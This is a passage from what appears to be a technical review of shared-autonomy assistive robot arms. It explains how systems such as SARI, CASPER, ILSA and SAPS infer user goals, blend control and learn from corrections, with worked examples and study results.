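This formula estimates the chance that the model's next proposal will repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the list contains what the user wants. If the model would never propose using the arm to hold a door open for a dog, generating more proposals will not add that goal, and the coverage can still reach 0.95.

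The language model updates the list at intervals. Between these updates, the user's commands change the weights at every time step:

new weight of goal i ∝ old weight of goal i × exp[γ(cos θᵢ + 1)]

Here, θᵢ is the angle between the direction of the user's command and the direction in which the robot would move to achieve goal i. Its cosine is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The constant γ sets how quickly the weights change. (The researchers call it β, but this report uses β for the robot share.) The software then divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

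Suppose the list contains a cup on the left, a plate straight ahead and a fridge on the right. The user pushes the joystick to the right, and γ is 1.

| Goal | Cosine | Factor per update | Starting weight | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Pick up the plate | 0 | 2.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Open the fridge | 1 | 7.39 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

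After the first update, for example, the fridge's weight is 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48 before division. The three results add up to 2.79, so the new weight is 1.48/2.79, or 0.53. After the second update it is 0.801, just above the 0.8 threshold at which the robot starts to help. The software also limits every weight to 0.95 so that the robot can still switch to another goal.

Policy blending uses the same kind of inference. The paper describes older methods as a special case of its own method, in which the software generates the list of goals only once. If the user opens the fridge, the paper's system can replace the old goals with new ones, such as taking out the milk.

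### Returning control when no goal fits

The weights always add up to 1, so they can't show that every goal on the list is wrong. The software therefore also checks the cosines. If all the cosines are negative, meaning the user's command points away from the robot's action for every goal, the robot selects no goal and the user has full control. The language model receives this information and can use it to propose different goals.

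This test catches only large mismatches. A command passes if it is within 90 degrees of the robot's action for any candidate, so a longer list makes passing more likely. If the actions pointed in random directions, a new command would fail one time in eight with three candidates and one time in 32 with five.

Suppose the user in the example wants a jar that is not on the list, and pushes in a direction 30 degrees from the fridge, towards the plate. The cosines are 0.87 for the fridge, 0.5 for the plate and −0.87 for the cup. The fridge is the best match, and after five updates its weight passes 0.8.

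The system limits the effect of a wrong guess by giving little help even when its confidence is high. Its robot share is 0 by default and rises to 0.1 once a goal passes the threshold. If the user and the software both command 10 cm/s, the wrong guess turns the arm's motion by about 3 degrees. A share of 0.6, the cap in one of the SARI studies, would turn it by about 18 degrees.

The disadvantage is that correct help is weak too. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm moves at a tenth of the speed the software commands. The user always opens and closes the gripper.

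### Turning corrections into skills

Once the robot has guessed that the user wants to open the fridge, it still needs to know how to pull the door. The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* stores each skill as a short program, which the language model writes using simple functions such as moving the hand to a given position. The robot fills in the current positions of the arm and the fridge when it runs the program, so the skill can still work if the object has moved or the wheelchair is parked at a different angle. SARI would need new recordings in either case.

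If a goal has no program yet, the software assumes a straight path to the object. This is enough to compare with the joystick's direction, but not to open a door. The user therefore steers the arm through the task, and the software records the motion and reduces it to a few waypoints. The language model then writes a program from the goal's name and these waypoints.

When the user has to correct an existing program, the model receives the old code and the corrected motion and writes a new version. For example, the first program might pull the fridge door straight back, although the handle moves in an arc. The user pushes sideways to follow the arc, and the next version can include that sideways motion. The software doesn't rewrite programs while the user is steering, because that would be too slow.

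SARI trains on all its recordings together, so one clumsy attempt has a limited effect. The newer system uses the most recent correction, so it can learn from one attempt but could also copy an unnecessary detour. The language model might leave out the detour, but it might also leave out a movement that the user made for a good reason.

### The study with 12 participants

The researchers tested the system with 12 people from a university campus (average age 22). Each participant did tabletop tasks using direct teleoperation, CASPER, SAPS and the new system. SAPS blends the person's commands with the actions of a large pretrained policy. In the first two scenes, the new system and CASPER had a library of suitable skills, and SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations of each task. In the third scene, none of the three had skills or training for the tasks. Participants repeated this scene three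 times with the new system so that it could learn.

When it had suitable skills, the new system succeeded more often than CASPER and SAPS and took less time. It also predicted the goal correctly more often than CASPER. In the third scene, the robot had no skills for the task, so participants had to steer throughout the first attempt. The robot then wrote programs from their motions, which reduced the time they spent steering on the next two attempts. By the third attempt, all participants succeeded, whereas about 67% of attempts with SAPS did.

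The paper describes the system as able to help with new tasks without any examples, but the third scene shows that this depends on the skill. The language model could propose the goal immediately, but the robot needed a demonstration before it could do much of the work. That is still far less repetition than SARI needed in its study, where people opened a drawer six times before their effort fell significantly.

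Participants had already done the same tasks twice with the new system before their third attempt, which gave it an unfair advantage over the other methods, and some of the improvement in success could come from practice. But the success rate and total time were similar to those for direct teleoperation, so the main benefit was that people spent less time steering. They seem to have valued this, since 11 of the 12 preferred the new system and the other participant preferred direct teleoperation.

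CASPER did much worse here than in the study by Liu and colleagues. Participants said it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. The researchers ran both CASPER and their own system on a different robot, with GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o. As with the rebuilt version of CASA, the result may depend partly on how one team set up another team's method. The software also recognised objects from printed markers, so the study did not test how well the system works when it has to identify them by appearance.

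### Improving a known task after every use

Prior knowledge can also come from simulation. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* describes ILSA, a system that starts with a policy trained on 50 simulated motions per task. A designer divides each task into steps, such as grasping a cereal container, moving it next to a bowl and pouring. The software places the objects at random, connects the steps with straight lines and generates joystick commands that point roughly in the right direction.

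The policy takes the user's command and the positions of the hand and objects, and outputs the arm's motion. If this motion differs from the command by more than 60 degrees, the robot pauses briefly. If the user keeps pushing the same way, the robot follows the user. SARI's discriminator can't check whether the motion and the command differ in this way.

After each use, ILSA trains on the new recording in three steps:

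- It removes detours that the robot caused. Suppose the arm rises into a shelf and the user has to bring it down and out. The software replaces this part with a straight line from where the robot's mistake began to where the user's correction ended.
- It trains the network on the corrected recording and the simulated motions together. The network produces one action from the scene alone and another that also takes the joystick into account. The new recording trains both, but the simulated motions train only the first, so that a single new recording can change the robot's behaviour without erasing its general knowledge.
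- It updates only the part of the network that processes the scene.

If the user steers around a bottle, the straight line in the first step may pass through the bottle. SARI has the opposite weakness, since it copies the whole recording, including any unnecessary detour.

The study had 20 participants who had never steered a robot. They took cereal from under a shelf and poured it into a bowl on top, and put a pill bottle into a drawer. The simulated motions had not included the shelf or the tight space around the drawer. All participants used direct teleoperation. Ten also used ILSA, and the other ten also used a version of the policy that did not learn.

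| Task | ILSA, first attempt (s) | ILSA, fourth attempt (s) | Average saving over direct teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring cereal | 92.1 | 47.9 | 13% |
| Storing a pill bottle | 82.0 | 52.7 | 51% |

Practice probably explains some of the improvement between attempts. But on the fourth attempt, people using ILSA were significantly faster than those using the version that did not learn (p < .01 for cereal and p < .001 for the bottle), while the two groups did not differ significantly in direct teleoperation. This is good evidence that ILSA's learning helped. The size of the benefit depends on the researchers' choice of tasks, because they deliberately left the obstacles out of the simulations. A fixed policy trained with a simulated shelf might have done much better.

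Unlike SARI, ILSA cannot recognize that a user wants to open a fridge unless a designer has simulated that task. For simulated tasks, ILSA improves after every attempt, while SARI retrained after every three in its study. ILSA's study also changed the positions of the objects on each attempt, which SARI's did not.

### Learning goals through conversation

A user who can speak or type could tell the robot what they want. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They use assistance games, which are mathematical models where a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it while helping. Earlier versions assume one fixed goal from a known set. In the paper's open-universe assistance games, the goal is a set of sentences that can grow, shrink and change. For example, "buy cake ingredients" might become "vanilla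 cake for 12", with "no dairy" added later.

Computing the best action exactly is infeasible, so a language model is used to propose goals, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. An earlier version of this method appeared in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024). To rank the goals, the model compares two at a time on how well they fit the conversation. A win adds two points in a goal's favour, and a loss adds two against it. A tie adds one point in favour of both goals if they are equally likely, or one against both if they are equally unlikely. A goal's score is its points in favour divided by its total points. For example, a goal with three wins, one favourable tie and one loss has 7 points in favour and 2 against, so it scores 7/9, or 0.78.

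Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. It picked the right answer every time when the candidates included rephrasings of every answer choice, but accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods, when the language model had to generate the candidates itself. Given the perfect score in the first test, most of the errors probably occurred because the generated list did not contain the right answer, and better ranking can't make up for a goal missing from the list.

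In their main tests, simulated users held conversations about shopping, household tasks and programming, and no person steered a robot. Conversation could still complement a joystick, because a user could name an unusual goal in one sentence when the robot guessed wrong. It would be less useful to people who have difficulty speaking or who can make a motion faster than they can describe it.

### Correcting actions without inferring a goal

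Other methods adjust the person's commands directly. Hagenow and colleagues describe an early example based on diffusion, which treats a clumsy command as a noisy version of a good one and partly removes the noise. In the simpler *SAPS*, a pretrained policy proposes an action based on camera images and a text instruction, and the software measures the angle θ between that action and the person's command. In one version, the robot's share of control is β = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), which is almost 1 if the two agree, 0.5 if they are at right angles and almost 0 if they are opposed. When the person lets go, the policy has full control. In tests on a real arm with 13 able-bodied people, the three versions of SAPS succeeded in 64% to 77% of attempts, compared with 34.5% for direct teleoperation and 8.3% for the policy alone. These methods don't need a list of goals, but they still depend on what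 the policy learned in training. The researchers acknowledge that SAPS can fail when the policy is confidently wrong. It also needs someone to put the task into words, so it doesn't solve the problem of a user who starts steering towards something the robot was never told about.

### Help on first use and learning personal habits

The fridge shows how prior knowledge and repetition contribute at different stages.

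| System | First attempt at the fridge | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SARI | The user steers throughout | Learns the user's own motion, with a clear benefit after about six attempts |
| CASPER | Can drive there, but has no skill for pulling the door | No change until a developer adds the skill |
| Particle filter | Can propose the goal, but the user steers if there is no skill | Can help from the second attempt, using a program based on the user's motion |
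| ILSA | Helps if a designer has simulated the task | Adjusts its motion after every attempt |

Pretrained models are most useful for common goals involving recognisable objects. Someone who steers the robot towards a cup for the first time probably wants to pick it up, so a robot that can already grasp cups can help immediately. For a person who needs 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit by direct teleoperation, this immediate help could matter more than any later improvement.

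But people who use assistive arms often do things in unusual ways. For example, the man in the home feeding study chose a waiting position for the arm that a language model might not propose and that does not fit the format of an action and an object. Liu and colleagues say CASPER does not support intentions as detailed as a precise path or style of motion. SARI could learn these habits without naming them, provided the positions stayed the same.

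In the particle filter, a goal's starting weight depends on how often the language model proposes it, but it could also depend on how often this user has chosen it. If someone opens the fridge most mornings, the fridge might start at 0.7, with the plate at 0.2 and the cup at 0.1. A single push to the right would then raise the fridge's weight to 0.89, and the robot would start to help after one update instead of two. Unusual goals that the user had pursued before could also stay on the list even if the language model never proposed them.

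A disabled user may not want help even when the system guesses the goal correctly and speeds up the motion. In the *SAPS* case study, a man with quadriplegia and a lot of experience with robot arms completed tasks on a real arm 15.5% faster with assistance and succeeded equally often. Yet he reported a higher workload with all three versions of the system than with direct teleoperation, which he ranked first. He had no training with the system and did not know which version he was using, so his opinion might change with experience.

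None of the studies of CASPER, the particle filter, ILSA or SAPS followed users over weeks. Participants in the ILSA study did each task four times per method, and those in the particle filter study repeated the unfamiliar tasks three times. Hagenow and colleagues note that most experiments in their review lasted less than an hour. They suggest that over months, people might change their habits to suit the robot, for example by drinking more coffee because it makes coffee well and tea badly. A robot with a pretrained model could encourage this from the first day, because it would help most with goals to which the model already assigns a high probability.
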